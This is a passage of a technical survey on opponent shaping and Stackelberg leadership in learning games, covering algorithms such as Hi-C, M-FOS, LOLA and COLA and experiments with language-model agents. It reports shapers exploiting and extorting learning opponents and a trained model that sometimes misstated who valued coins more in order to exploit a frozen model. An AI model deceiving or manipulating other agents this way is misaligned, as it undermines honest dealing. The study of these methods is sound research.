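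x − η · L1(x + δΔ, y)/(δΔ).

One measurement seems too little to find a slope, but it works on average. If the follower has reached its best response by the end of the period, the average over the two coin results is

[L1(x + δ, r(x + δ)) − L1(x − δ, r(x − δ))]/(2δ),

which is approximately the slope of L1(x, r(x)). The leader therefore follows a noisy version of the leader's gradient without knowing L2.

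In the nth period the step size is η_n, the shift is δ_n and the length is k_n. The convergence proof needs four conditions:

- The follower settles on a single best response to each x, and that response varies smoothly with x.
- The leader's loss is smooth, and both players' choices stay within bounds.
- η_n and δ_n shrink to zero, the sum of all η_n is infinite, and the sum of all (η_n/δ_n)² is finite.
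- The follower's distance from its best response at the end of each period shrinks faster than δ_n.

The last condition is the demanding one because the update divides by δ_n, so the same error in the follower's response distorts the estimated slope more as the shifts get smaller. Under these conditions, Loftin and colleagues prove that the leader converges with probability one to the points where its gradient is zero, if there are any. If those points are all isolated and stable for gradient descent on L1(x, r(x)), the leader reaches a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof covers both general-sum and zero-sum games because the follower's response at the end of each period gets ever closer to its true best response.

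How long a period must be depends on how fast the follower learns. Suppose the follower takes gradient steps of size s, its curvature is at least h, and it never starts a period further than B from its best response. If s is small enough, its distance after k rounds is at most (1 − sh)^(k/2) · B. Requiring this to be no more than δ_n/n^p, for some p > 0, gives the commitment schedule

k_n = 2[ln B + ln(1/δ_n) + p ln n] / ln(1/(1 − sh)),

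rounded up. In the duopoly used earlier, h is 2 and B can be 12. With s = 0.1, δ_n = n^(−0.4) and p = 0.1, the leader holds its first choice for 23 rounds, its hundredth for 43 and its ten-thousandth for 64. The periods have to keep getting longer, but only logarithmically.

Loftin and colleagues tested Hi-C in a duopoly with price 50 − x − y and a unit cost of 1. It converged to the Stackelberg outputs of 24.5 and 12.25 when paired with a gradient learner. The method worked, but the test doesn't illustrate the theorem, because the shifts shrank so quickly that (η_n/δ_n)² grew over time.

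The leader no longer needs to know the follower's loss, but it still has to know something about sh to set the schedule. Loftin and colleagues suggest using the slowest rate the follower might plausibly have. This works only if the curvature of the follower's loss has a known lower bound. A follower on a nearly flat part of its loss can appear to have settled when it is still far from its best response.

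### The slower player can lead

A leader that holds each choice for many rounds is slower than the follower, and in some settings a player can choose to be the slower or the faster one. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study this choice in a game between a decision-maker who fits a predictive model, such as a bank scoring loan applicants, and people who change their data to get better predictions. Most earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads.

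Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on who updates more often. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, their success depends on how well those emails do against the retrained filter, so the spammers lead. A platform that can react almost instantly may therefore give up the lead unintentionally.

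Learning provably converges whether the decision-maker updates more slowly or more quickly than the others. A slow decision-maker can reach its own Stackelberg equilibrium by perturbing its model and observing the result, much as in Hi-C, provided its loss after the others respond is convex. The periods between its updates need not grow longer if the followers use gradient descent on losses with enough curvature, because the followers start each period where they finished the last and the perturbation has a fixed size. With a fast decision-maker, the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which the others lead.

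Being slow does not by itself make a player a leader. In the duopoly, a naive player 1 did not lead even though the follower reacted instantly. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the slower player also judges each choice by its loss after the other player has reacted.

The faster player sometimes benefits from following. In one of their examples, the decision-maker runs a linear regression, and the agents can shift their features by at most 2 to raise their predictions. With the true coefficients scaled to length 1, their formulas give:

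| | Agents' shift | Decision-maker's added loss | Agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the agents follow, they shift as far as they can, and the regression gives their features less weight. When they lead, they limit the shift to 1 because they know a larger one would reduce that weight, and both sides do better. The decision-maker gains nothing by leading here, because its equilibrium as leader is also a Nash equilibrium.

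### Followers that only promise no regret

A leader may not know how its opponent learns, only that it learns competently. The usual way to state this is through regret, which compares the follower's total loss with that of the best single choice in hindsight. After T rounds it is

Σ L2(x_t, y_t) − min_y Σ L2(x_t, y).

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other player does. If a leader plays the same x forever, a no-regret follower must do as well on average as a best response to x.

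This is enough for leadership if the leader knows the follower's payoffs. Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that such a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff per round, under mild conditions on the game. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) cite this result in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* and study repeated games with finitely many actions where the leader does not know the follower's payoffs.

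A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs, and knows only that the follower is no-regret, cannot in general steer it. The proof uses two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. For any algorithm the leader might use, some no-regret follower lets the leader reach its Stackelberg payoff in one game but keeps it a constant amount per round below that benchmark in the other. The leader cannot reliably learn which game it is in, because a no-regret follower can give some misleading responses as long as the total payoff it loses by doing so grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the leader knew the game, it could steer the follower in either one.

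The leader therefore has to learn which responses its strategies produce. Conitzer's game from earlier shows how accurately it has to learn this. Player 1 commits to up with probability q, and player 2 prefers right when q is below one half and left when it is above. Player 1's payoff is highest, at 2.5, when q is exactly one half and player 2 plays right. But player 2 is indifferent there, so it could play left forever without regret.

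Player 1 should therefore step back to q = 1/2 − d. This costs it d per round, but each time player 2 plays left it now loses 2d. If player 2's total regret is at most R, it can play left in at most R/(2d) rounds, and each of these costs player 1 a further 2. Player 1's total shortfall is then at most

dT + R/d,

which is smallest when d = √(R/T), where it equals 2√(RT). With T = 10,000 and R = 100, player 1 should play up with probability 0.4 and can count on an average of at least 2.3. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for finite games in general, and show that its growth rate is essentially the best possible.

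They also give two kinds of follower whose payoffs a leader can learn. One has two actions and always moves towards whichever would have been better against the leader's last choice. The direction it moves shows which action it prefers, so a leader in Conitzer's game could find the threshold of one half by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The other uses stochastic mirror ascent, a generalised form of gradient ascent, with step sizes and a distance measure that the leader knows. The leader plays each of its actions many times, observes how the follower's probabilities change, and infers the payoffs from those changes.

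The impossibility result does not rule out leadership over a naive gradient learner, but it shows that justifying leadership takes a stronger assumption than that the opponent is learning.

### An opponent that chooses how to learn

A rational opponent would choose its learning rule with the leader in mind, whereas a naive learner's rule is fixed. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model this choice as a game in which each player picks an algorithm for the whole repeated interaction. They look for pairs of algorithms where neither player could gain in the long run by switching.

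If player 1 knows the game exactly, there is always a pair of algorithms that gives it its Stackelberg payoff and that neither player has reason to switch from. Player 1 plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round. Player 2 uses an algorithm with no swap regret, which means it would not have gained appreciably by consistently replacing one of its actions with another, such as playing right every time it played left. Player 2 has no reason to switch because it learns the best response, and player 1 has none because no algorithm can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff against an opponent with no swap regret. The theorem proves only that such a pair exists, so the players might end up with a different one.

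The less informed player has no such guarantee. For any level of information short of certainty, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct two possible games for which no equilibrium between the players' algorithms gives player 2 its average Stackelberg payoff. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can learn which one it is in only from its initial information and player 1's behaviour. But player 1 prefers the outcome that player 2 would choose as leader in the first game, so it would behave as if it were in the first game even when it was in the second.

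In some equilibria, player 2 does identify the game, but if it used that knowledge to lead, player 1 would switch to an algorithm that concealed the game. Information from outside the interaction would solve this problem, because player 1 could not distort it.

When neither player is fully informed, the one with better initial information may lose its advantage. In one example with two possible games, player 2's payoffs from a certain action lie between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. Player 2 can therefore identify the game in one round, while player 1 learns nothing from its own payoffs.

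These results suggest that the success of learning leaders depends more on obliging followers than it had appeared. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that earlier work paired a far-sighted leader with a follower that did not consider how its responses would affect the leader's later choices.

### A follower that misreports its payoffs

A follower that does consider this can exploit the leader's calculation. In Conitzer's game, the follower's true payoff from right is 1 when the leader plays down and 0 when it plays up, and its payoff from left is the reverse. A truthful follower gets about 0.5, because the leader plays up almost half the time.

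Suppose the follower instead claims that right is worth only 0.01 when the leader plays down. Right then appears to be the better reply only if q is below about 0.01. The leader can get at most 1 if the follower plays left, but about 2.01 by playing down 99 per cent of the time, so it commits to the latter. The follower's true payoff rises from about 0.5 to 0.99, and the leader's falls from about 2.5 to 2.01.

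If the leader learns by watching responses, the follower doesn't need to announce false payoffs and can simply behave as if they were true. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that leaders will often find such consistent behaviour almost impossible to detect. They build on a theorem by Birmpas and colleagues (2021), which shows that in games with finitely many actions, a follower can use this method to induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. The leader's maximin payoff in Conitzer's game is 1, so the follower can take away the leader's entire gain from commitment.

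The follower in that theorem knows the leader's payoffs. Chen and colleagues show that a follower who doesn't know them can still learn the best lie by reporting different false payoffs and observing what the leader commits to. The number of trials and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. They assume that the follower can check whether a given lie produces a given equilibrium, and that the leader optimises afresh against each report without suspecting a lie. The second assumption is more plausible for an online platform, where one user can open many accounts, than for a single long-term opponent, who might well become suspicious.

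Suppose player 2 in the duopoly always produces 6 units. A leader that learns by experiment, as in Hi-C, would find that player 2 doesn't respond to its output, and would settle on 3 units, its best reply to 6. Player 2 then earns 18, the profit the leader would earn if player 2 followed, and player 1 earns 9.

### Learning to shape over the whole learning run

M-FOS, introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), learns how an opponent adapts without being given the opponent's learning rule. Like the Good Shepherd, it accounts for the opponent's whole learning run. But it doesn't differentiate through the opponent's updates, and it can change its own strategy during the run.

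M-FOS treats the learning process as a larger game whose state consists of both players' current strategies. In each step, the shaper chooses a strategy, both players play one episode of the original game with their current strategies, and the shaper receives its total reward from that episode. The opponent then updates. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) explains that the shaper updates only at the end of a trial, which is a series of episodes, using ordinary reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search to find the choices that give the highest total reward.

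The shaper is still a leader of sorts, but it commits to a plan for reacting to the opponent's learning, not to one strategy in the original game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recall that always playing the Stackelberg strategy is optimal against an opponent with no swap regret, but not necessarily against common algorithms that are only no-regret. A shaper that changes its play as the opponent learns may therefore earn more than a Stackelberg leader. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS earned more than the reward for mutual cooperation against every opponent tested, partly through extortion.

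### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chooses its action by producing a single token. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, run in five parallel games. The opponent updates after every episode, but the shaper updates only after the whole trial. The shaper's prompt contains the last pair of actions and a running count of each outcome, while the opponent's contains only the last pair.

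After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average rewards per round over five training runs, or ten for the naive pairs in Chicken and Stag Hunt:

| | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and going straight is the better choice only if the other swerves. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Interpreting opponent shaping as leadership fits both results, because committing to going straight makes swerving the other player's best response, and committing to hunting stag makes hunting stag the best response. Naive learners reached one or the other of Chicken's two equilibria, and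 in Stag Hunt 90 per cent of their runs ended with both players hunting hare.

The other two results cannot be Stackelberg equilibria, because a follower that best-responded would have done better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it ended up with 0.10. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, the opponent could have averaged zero by choosing at random. The shaper held its parameters fixed while the opponent learned, as a leader would, but it profited from the opponent's failure to find a good response.

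The result did not depend on the opponent's starting point. Against opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a control experiment, one naive learner received a summary of the current episode's outcomes, but this extra information alone was not enough for shaping. Every opponent was the same small model trained in the same way, so the experiments don't establish whether a better learner would avoid being shaped.

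The same method can also produce cooperation if the shaper's rewards favor it. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward, the opponent's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The opponent's own incentives had not changed, so this is closer to what a leader could achieve by rewarding cooperation.

### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment shapes opponents with a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average from the same situation, and a standard learner makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Write A1_t and A2_t for the two players' advantages in round t. Player 1 replaces A1_t with

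A1_t + βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) A1_k) · A2_t,

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the correction. If player 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and the correction favours actions that help player 2. If it has done worse, the correction favours actions that hurt player 2. The derivation assumes that player 2 is more likely to choose actions to which it assigns a higher long-run value.

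In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger open model than the one in the ShapeLLM experiments. The model played against its current version and saved copies of earlier ones. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players need to share private information to find out who values it more.

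Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning claimed all the coins and earned 27.5 per round against each other. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6, out of a possible total of about 50. Against the greedy models, they earned 26.2 while their opponents earned 30.0, so they were only slightly exploitable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and defected against a player that always defected.

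In another experiment, Piche and colleagues came close to testing leadership directly by freezing a trained model and letting a new one learn against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The frozen model was fully committed because it could not adapt, and the new model learned to cooperate. When they used a frozen GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort instead, the new model learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which player valued the coins more. Commitment helps a leader only if its strategy makes it worthwhile for the follower to respond in a way that benefits the leader.

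The leader reading therefore fits the finished model, at least roughly, since cooperation was the best response the newcomer found. No one has tested whether a leader could have obtained more from the same follower. The reading fits the training less well, because both players update together and each update uses the other's advantages, which an independent opponent would not normally disclose. The training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried Trust-and-Split on another model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs broke down.

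*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend money to reduce climate risk, but the benefits go to everyone. Duque and colleagues made this spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulator, because they found almost no conflict between private and collective interests there. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached the same final climate risk with much less spending, because companies spent only when it mattered most.

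Duque and colleagues attribute part of this success to an early bias towards cooperation. The learner estimates its expected reward as it trains. While its strategy is improving, that estimate lags behind, so results look better than expected and past advantages are positive on average. If the average of the sum in the formula is b, the correction includes a term βγb · A2_t, which favours helping the other player regardless of what that player has done. When βγb = 1, this term has the same effect as adding the other player's reward to the learner's own, but it fades as the estimates catch up.

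The bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agents trained to maximise the sum of all rewards did badly once there were more than two companies and two investors. But neither the bias nor the set-up resembles Stackelberg leadership. The bias favours helping unconditionally, whereas a Stackelberg leader helps the follower only when this improves the follower's response for the leader. All the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another, so no company committed to a strategy while the others adapted to it.

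## When both players try to lead

A shaper gains in the duopoly because its rival gives way, but the rival has the same reason to shape. In self-play, both players use the same shaping algorithm, so both always try to lead.

Levi and colleagues study the Stackelberg strategy profile, the outcome in which both players lead. Player 1 chooses the x that minimises L1(x, r(x)), where r(x) is player 2's best response. Player 2 chooses the y that minimises L2(b(y), y), where b(y) is player 1's best response. Unlike in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player best-responds, neither player has to best-respond in this profile, so both can be wrong about what the other will do.

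### Two leaders in one market

In the duopoly, where the price is 12 − x − y and production costs nothing, a firm that leads produces 6. If both firms produce 6, the price falls to zero and each earns nothing instead of the 18 it expected. Levi and colleagues call such a shortfall an "arrogance penalty".

Von Stackelberg considered this case and named it the Bowley duopoly, after the economist Arthur Bowley. Wako and Ohta write in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* that von Stackelberg thought a market with one leader and one follower could not last, because the follower earns less and will eventually try to lead again. *Stackelberg*, a chapter in *Disequilibrium Economics*, describes the result as economic warfare, which the firm with better financial backing would presumably win.

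Wako and Ohta find a setting where two leaders are stable. A manufacturer sells through two retailers and pays them rebates to behave as leaders. Competition between the retailers eliminates the retail margin, so the manufacturer sells more, and the rebates give each retailer what a sole leader would have earned. The manufacturer is still better off after paying the rebates, but the retailers would earn nothing without them.

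Two shapers can reach the same outcome by learning. If both firms use exact LOLA with α = 1/2, their gradients are x − 6 and y − 6. Neither gradient depends on the other firm's output, so both outputs converge to 6, where the price is zero.

The original version of LOLA, which leaves out the anticipation term, reduces profits less. The gradients are 3x/2 + y − 12 and x + 3y/2 − 12, and both are zero when each firm produces 4.8. The price is 2.4 and each firm earns 11.52, compared with 16 at the Nash equilibrium. An original LOLA player still produces less when its rival produces more, so two of them restrain each other. An exact LOLA player ignores its rival's output. It loses no profit by doing so against a naive firm, which cuts its own output, but the result is ruinous when both firms ignore each other's output.

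The two versions of LOLA also give the firms different incentives to shape. A naive firm earns 16 against another naive firm and 9 against a shaper with α = 1/2. Switching to original LOLA raises these payoffs to 18 and 11.52, so each firm gains by switching whatever the other does. But if both switch, each earns 11.52 instead of 16, which makes the choice a Prisoner's Dilemma. With exact LOLA, a firm facing another shaper would earn 9 by staying naive and nothing by shaping.

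### When leaders agree

In some games, both players can try to lead without conflict. Levi and colleagues computed the Stackelberg strategy profile for several small games and found that in five of them it was the Nash equilibrium that was best for both players. In Stag Hunt, for example, each player would commit to hunting stag, which is also the best reply to that commitment. They call a game "non-coincidental" if the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. The duopoly is non-coincidental because both players would commit to an output of 6, but the best reply to 6 is 3.

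They also argue that the profile is a reasonable solution concept in its own right. It is unique in almost every two-player game, whereas a game can have many Nash equilibria. It can also exist where no Nash equilibrium does. Their example is the game in which Letcher showed that no learning rule can both settle and avoid strict maxima. Its Stackelberg strategy profile is x = y = 0, which gives both players a reward of 0. If one player switches to its best response, the other's reward falls to −0.654. That is still better than the worst point of the cycles many learning algorithms fall into, where the reward is typically below −1.

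The profile in this game is the strict maximum that Letcher treats as undesirable. Levi and colleagues defend it as a robust choice for a cautious player. But a player that can see the other keeping its strategy fixed would have good reason to change its own.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues designed the tandem game to show how LOLA can fail when both players use it. Two people sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. Their losses are

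L1 = (x + y)² − 2x and L2 = (x + y)² − 2y.

The squared term is smallest when the forces cancel, but the other terms reward each rider for pedalling forwards.

Both entries of the simultaneous gradient equal 2(x + y − 1), so every point on the line x + y = 1 is a fixed point for naive learners. Their losses there are 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, which average zero. Every entry of the game Jacobian is 2, so it is positive semidefinite but not invertible. Letcher and colleagues call these fixed points stable, though they meet only a weaker definition of stability than the one given earlier. Naive learners with small steps converge to the line from any starting point.

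A sole leader in this game always gains by pedalling harder, while the follower pedals backwards to compensate. The follower's best response is y = 1 − x, which leaves the leader with a loss of 1 − 2x. The leader's gradient is therefore −2 everywhere, and there is no Stackelberg equilibrium unless something limits the forces. Levi and colleagues limit them to between −2 and 3. A sole leader then chooses 3 and the follower chooses −2, for losses of −5 and 5. If both riders lead, both choose 3 and each has a loss of 30.

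LOLA players behave similarly. One Taylor LOLA player with α = 0.1, paired with a naive learner, brings x + y to rest at 1.125, but x keeps rising and y keeps falling. The shaper's loss falls without limit at the naive player's expense. If both players use Taylor LOLA, each has the gradient

2[(1 − 4α)(x + y) − (1 − 2α)],

and for α below 1/4 they settle, given small steps, where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

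With α = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9 instead of zero. Letcher and colleagues found the same average in 300 training runs. Both players do worse than naive learners because each pushes forwards, expecting the other to give way.

For positive α, (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) is greater than 1 only when α is below 1/4, not for every value as Letcher and colleagues state. At α = 1/4 the gradient is −1 everywhere, so both players push harder forever. Above 1/4 the formula still gives a line where the gradient is zero, but that line repels the players.

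Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, works out the resting line for exact LOLA:

x + y = (1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)².

With α = 0.1 this is about 1.31, for an average loss of 0.41. The pair does worse as each player comes closer to being a proper Stackelberg leader. The sum grows without limit as α approaches 1/2, the inverse of the follower's curvature. At that value, the exact LOLA gradient is −2, the same as a true leader's.

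A designer could avoid the damage by using SOS, which weakens the shaping term so that two players return to the line x + y = 1. But when Hutter paired a LOLA player with an SOS player, the LOLA player exploited the SOS player. LOLA was the better choice whichever algorithm the other player used, yet two SOS players did better than two LOLA players. Independent owners choosing between the algorithms therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Hutter expects them to choose LOLA unless they can coordinate.

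### Players who expect to meet a shaper

LOLA's forecast assumes a naive opponent, so two LOLA players are mistaken about each other. Letcher and colleagues describe the players' behaviour as arrogant. Earlier work suggested that this mistake causes LOLA players to leave the stable fixed points. If so, players who model each other correctly should stay there.

Foerster and colleagues had already proposed higher-order versions of LOLA. A second-order player assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, a third-order player assumes that its opponent is second-order, and so on. They tested second-order LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to see whether it would set off an arms race. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA raised a player's own loss per round from 1.04 to 1.17 against a LOLA player, and from 1.28 to 1.46 against a naive learner.

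The second result is unsurprising, since a second-order player has the wrong model of a naive opponent. The first is more encouraging for LOLA, because the second-order player had the right model of its opponent and still gained nothing. But the evidence is limited to one game, one extra order and one step size. Foerster and colleagues themselves expected that an opponent using a global search might be able to exploit LOLA.

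Willi and colleagues took the idea to its limit. Write h1ₙ and h2ₙ for the steps that the two players take at order n, where order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA. Each order differentiates through the one below it:

h1ₙ₊₁ = −α · d/dx L1(x, y + h2ₙ(x, y)),

h2ₙ₊₁ = −α · d/dy L2(x + h1ₙ(x, y), y).

Here α is both the step size and the look-ahead rate. If the steps and their derivatives converge as n grows, then two players who take the limiting steps predict each other correctly.

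The limit does not always exist. In the tandem game with α = 1, each player's step at order n is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

Starting from x + y = 0, a naive learner takes a step of 2, a LOLA player 6, a second-order player 14 and a third-order player 30. Every player except the naive learner expects that adding one unit to x will make the opponent's step two units smaller. It takes a larger step when it expects a larger one from the opponent, because it is trying to reduce the opponent's step.

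For smaller α, successive orders can converge. Let u be the change in x + y that a player expects from adding one unit to x, once the opponent has taken its next step. Moving up one order replaces u with 1 − 2αu². A naive learner expects no reaction, so the sequence starts at u = 1, and it converges only if α is below about 3/8.

### Competitive gradient descent

Computing ever higher orders is expensive even when they converge, so a formula for the limit would be useful. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, appeared to provide one. Their starting point is that an ordinary gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving far. For two players, they replace this with a small game that the players solve afresh in every round. Player 1 chooses its step Δx to minimise

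D1L1·Δx + D2L1·Δy + D12L1·Δx·Δy + Δx²/(2α),

and player 2 chooses Δy in the same way. The product Δx·Δy keeps the interaction between the players, which a linear approximation would lose. The players then take the steps that form the Nash equilibrium of this small game:

(Δx, Δy) = −α(I + αJ°)⁻¹ξ,

where J° is the game Jacobian with its diagonal blocks set to zero.

When α is small, the inverse expands into the series I − αJ° + α²J°² − …. Keeping only the first term gives naive learning. Keeping two terms gives a player that expects the other to be naive, keeping three gives a player that expects the other to expect it to be naive, and so on. Schäfer and Anandkumar wrote that the series would recover higher-order LOLA. If that were right, the full formula would give two shapers that correctly anticipate each other.

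Willi and colleagues proved that the series gives higher-order LookAhead instead. This is because a player at a Nash equilibrium of the small game takes the other player's step, Δy, as fixed. Player 1's loss includes the effect of that step, D2L1·Δy, but this term drops out when player 1 chooses Δx. LOLA's shaping term depends on D2L1·Δy, because a shaper chooses x partly to change Δy. Players who use competitive gradient descent therefore forecast each other's steps in the small game correctly without trying to influence them.

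This is an advantage in the tandem game. Each player's step is −2α(x + y − 1)/(1 + 2α), which is zero on the line x + y = 1, and the players converge to that line for any positive α. The method is also robust in zero-sum games. Schäfer and Anandkumar prove local convergence under conditions on each player's own curvature, with a guarantee that improves as the players interact more strongly. When they tested a small adversarial network on data in two clusters, the method worked at all four step sizes they tried, while the competing methods cycled and then diverged.

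Competitive gradient descent can still diverge when curvature is steep. With L1 = 6(x² − y²), L2 = −L1 and a step size of 0.2, there is no interaction between the players to correct for, so the method diverges just as naive learning does.

### Consistent shapers

Willi and colleagues' own method, COLA (Consistent LOLA), avoids the infinite series. Suppose the players' updates are given by functions f1 and f2 of the current point. The two functions are consistent if

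f1(x, y) = −α · d/dx L1(x, y + f2(x, y)),

f2(x, y) = −α · d/dy L2(x + f1(x, y), y).

Each player then follows LOLA but differentiates through the update the other player will actually make. COLA represents f1 and f2 with neural networks and trains them to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation at randomly sampled points. The players then use the trained functions to learn the game itself. COLA needs only second derivatives, whereas each higher order of LOLA requires derivatives one order higher.

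The table gives Willi and colleagues' measure of inconsistency in the tandem game, where zero means that both equations hold exactly.

| α | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 | 128 | 131,072 | below 10⁻¹³ |

Higher orders help at α = 0.1 and 0.3 but not at 0.5 or above, which fits the limit of 3/8. COLA finds consistent updates at every α in the table.

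These updates show that the diagnosis is wrong. For α = 1, one consistent solution is f1 = f2 = −2(x + y + 1), which equals −4 at every point on the line x + y = 1. Two players who start on the line therefore leave it immediately, even though they predict each other perfectly. Willi and colleagues also prove that, for any α, no pair of linear consistent updates in this game preserves more than one of the stable fixed points.

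The equations show what goes wrong. Suppose both updates were zero at a point where ξ = 0. The first equation would then require

D2L1 · ∂f2/∂x = 0.

So either player 2's choice makes no difference to player 1, or player 2's update doesn't respond to x. In the tandem game, D2L1 is 2 everywhere on the line, so player 2's choice does matter to player 1. As long as player 2 responds to x at all, player 1 can gain by moving off the line to influence player 2. An accurate model of player 2 only helps player 1 decide how far to move.

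Consistency does reduce the damage. Solving the equations with linear updates shows that the players who correspond to the limit of higher-order LOLA rest at

x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2,

where their average loss is 2α. With α = 0.1, the methods compare as follows.

| Both players use | x + y at rest | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or competitive gradient descent | 1 | 0 |
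| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Original LOLA | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Taylor LOLA | 1.33 | 0.44 |

About half of exact LOLA's loss at this α therefore comes from misjudging the opponent. The rest comes from shaping itself.

In the duopoly, consistency can remove the damage entirely. With α = 1/2, the linear consistent updates are f1 = 4 − x and f2 = 4 − y. Both firms go straight to the Nash output of 4, whereas exact LOLA would take each to 6 and the price to zero. The condition above explains this too, because neither update depends on the other firm's output, so there is nothing to shape. But α = 1/2 is a special case, and with α = 1/4 consistent firms produce 4.2 each and earn 15.12, still more than the 13.5 they earn under exact LOLA.

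### What consistency improves

The clearest gain is in convergence. In the cycling game L1 = xy, L2 = −xy, the only linear consistent updates are

f1 = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²) and f2 = −α(−x + 2αy)/(1 + 2α²).

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)², which is below 1 for every positive α and falls as α grows. The table compares this factor with those for LOLA and competitive gradient descent, again with α as both step size and look-ahead rate.

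| α | LOLA | Competitive gradient descent | Consistent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 53 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

LOLA is slightly faster at α = 0.5 but diverges at 1 and above. Competitive gradient descent also converges at every α, so this robustness does not require opponent shaping. Because the game is zero-sum, the example cannot show whether consistent shaping leads to better fixed points.

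Willi and colleagues saw similar robustness in other games. In the tandem game at α = 0.8, COLA converged, but LOLA, SOS and higher-order LOLA did not. In Matching Pennies at α = 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower α. More consistent updates also tended to produce steadier losses during training.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA players with α = 1 learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and came close to the lowest possible total loss. With α = 0.03, all the methods led to defection. These results are harder to interpret because COLA's networks did not solve the equations well in this game. Their inconsistency was 0.16 at α = 0.03, compared with 0.002 for plain LOLA, and 1.06 at α = 1. Errors in the networks, as well as consistency, may therefore have contributed to the cooperation at α = 1.

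Consistent updates also need not be unique. The tandem game with α = 1 has a second solution, f1 = f2 = −(x + y − 2)/2. Players who use it reach x + y = 2 in one step, while players who use the first solution move further and further from the line x + y = −1, where their updates are zero. COLA tended to find similar solutions in repeated runs, but it trains both players' functions together. Two independent players would have to arrive at the same solution without joint training, and each would need to know the other's loss.

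### An older kind of consistency

Economists' models of conjectural variations have a similar requirement. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) describe the equilibrium in these models as a kind of double-sided Stackelberg equilibrium. It is consistent if both players' beliefs about each other's responses are correct.

In the duopoly, suppose each firm believes that its rival will change output by c units for every unit it adds itself. Its best output is then (12 − y)/(2 + c), so its own true response to the rival has slope −1/(2 + c). Now let both firms repeatedly replace their beliefs with the true slope:

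| Belief c | Output of each firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1/2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| −2/3 | 5.14 | 1.71 |
| −3/4 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| limit: −1 | 6 | 0 |

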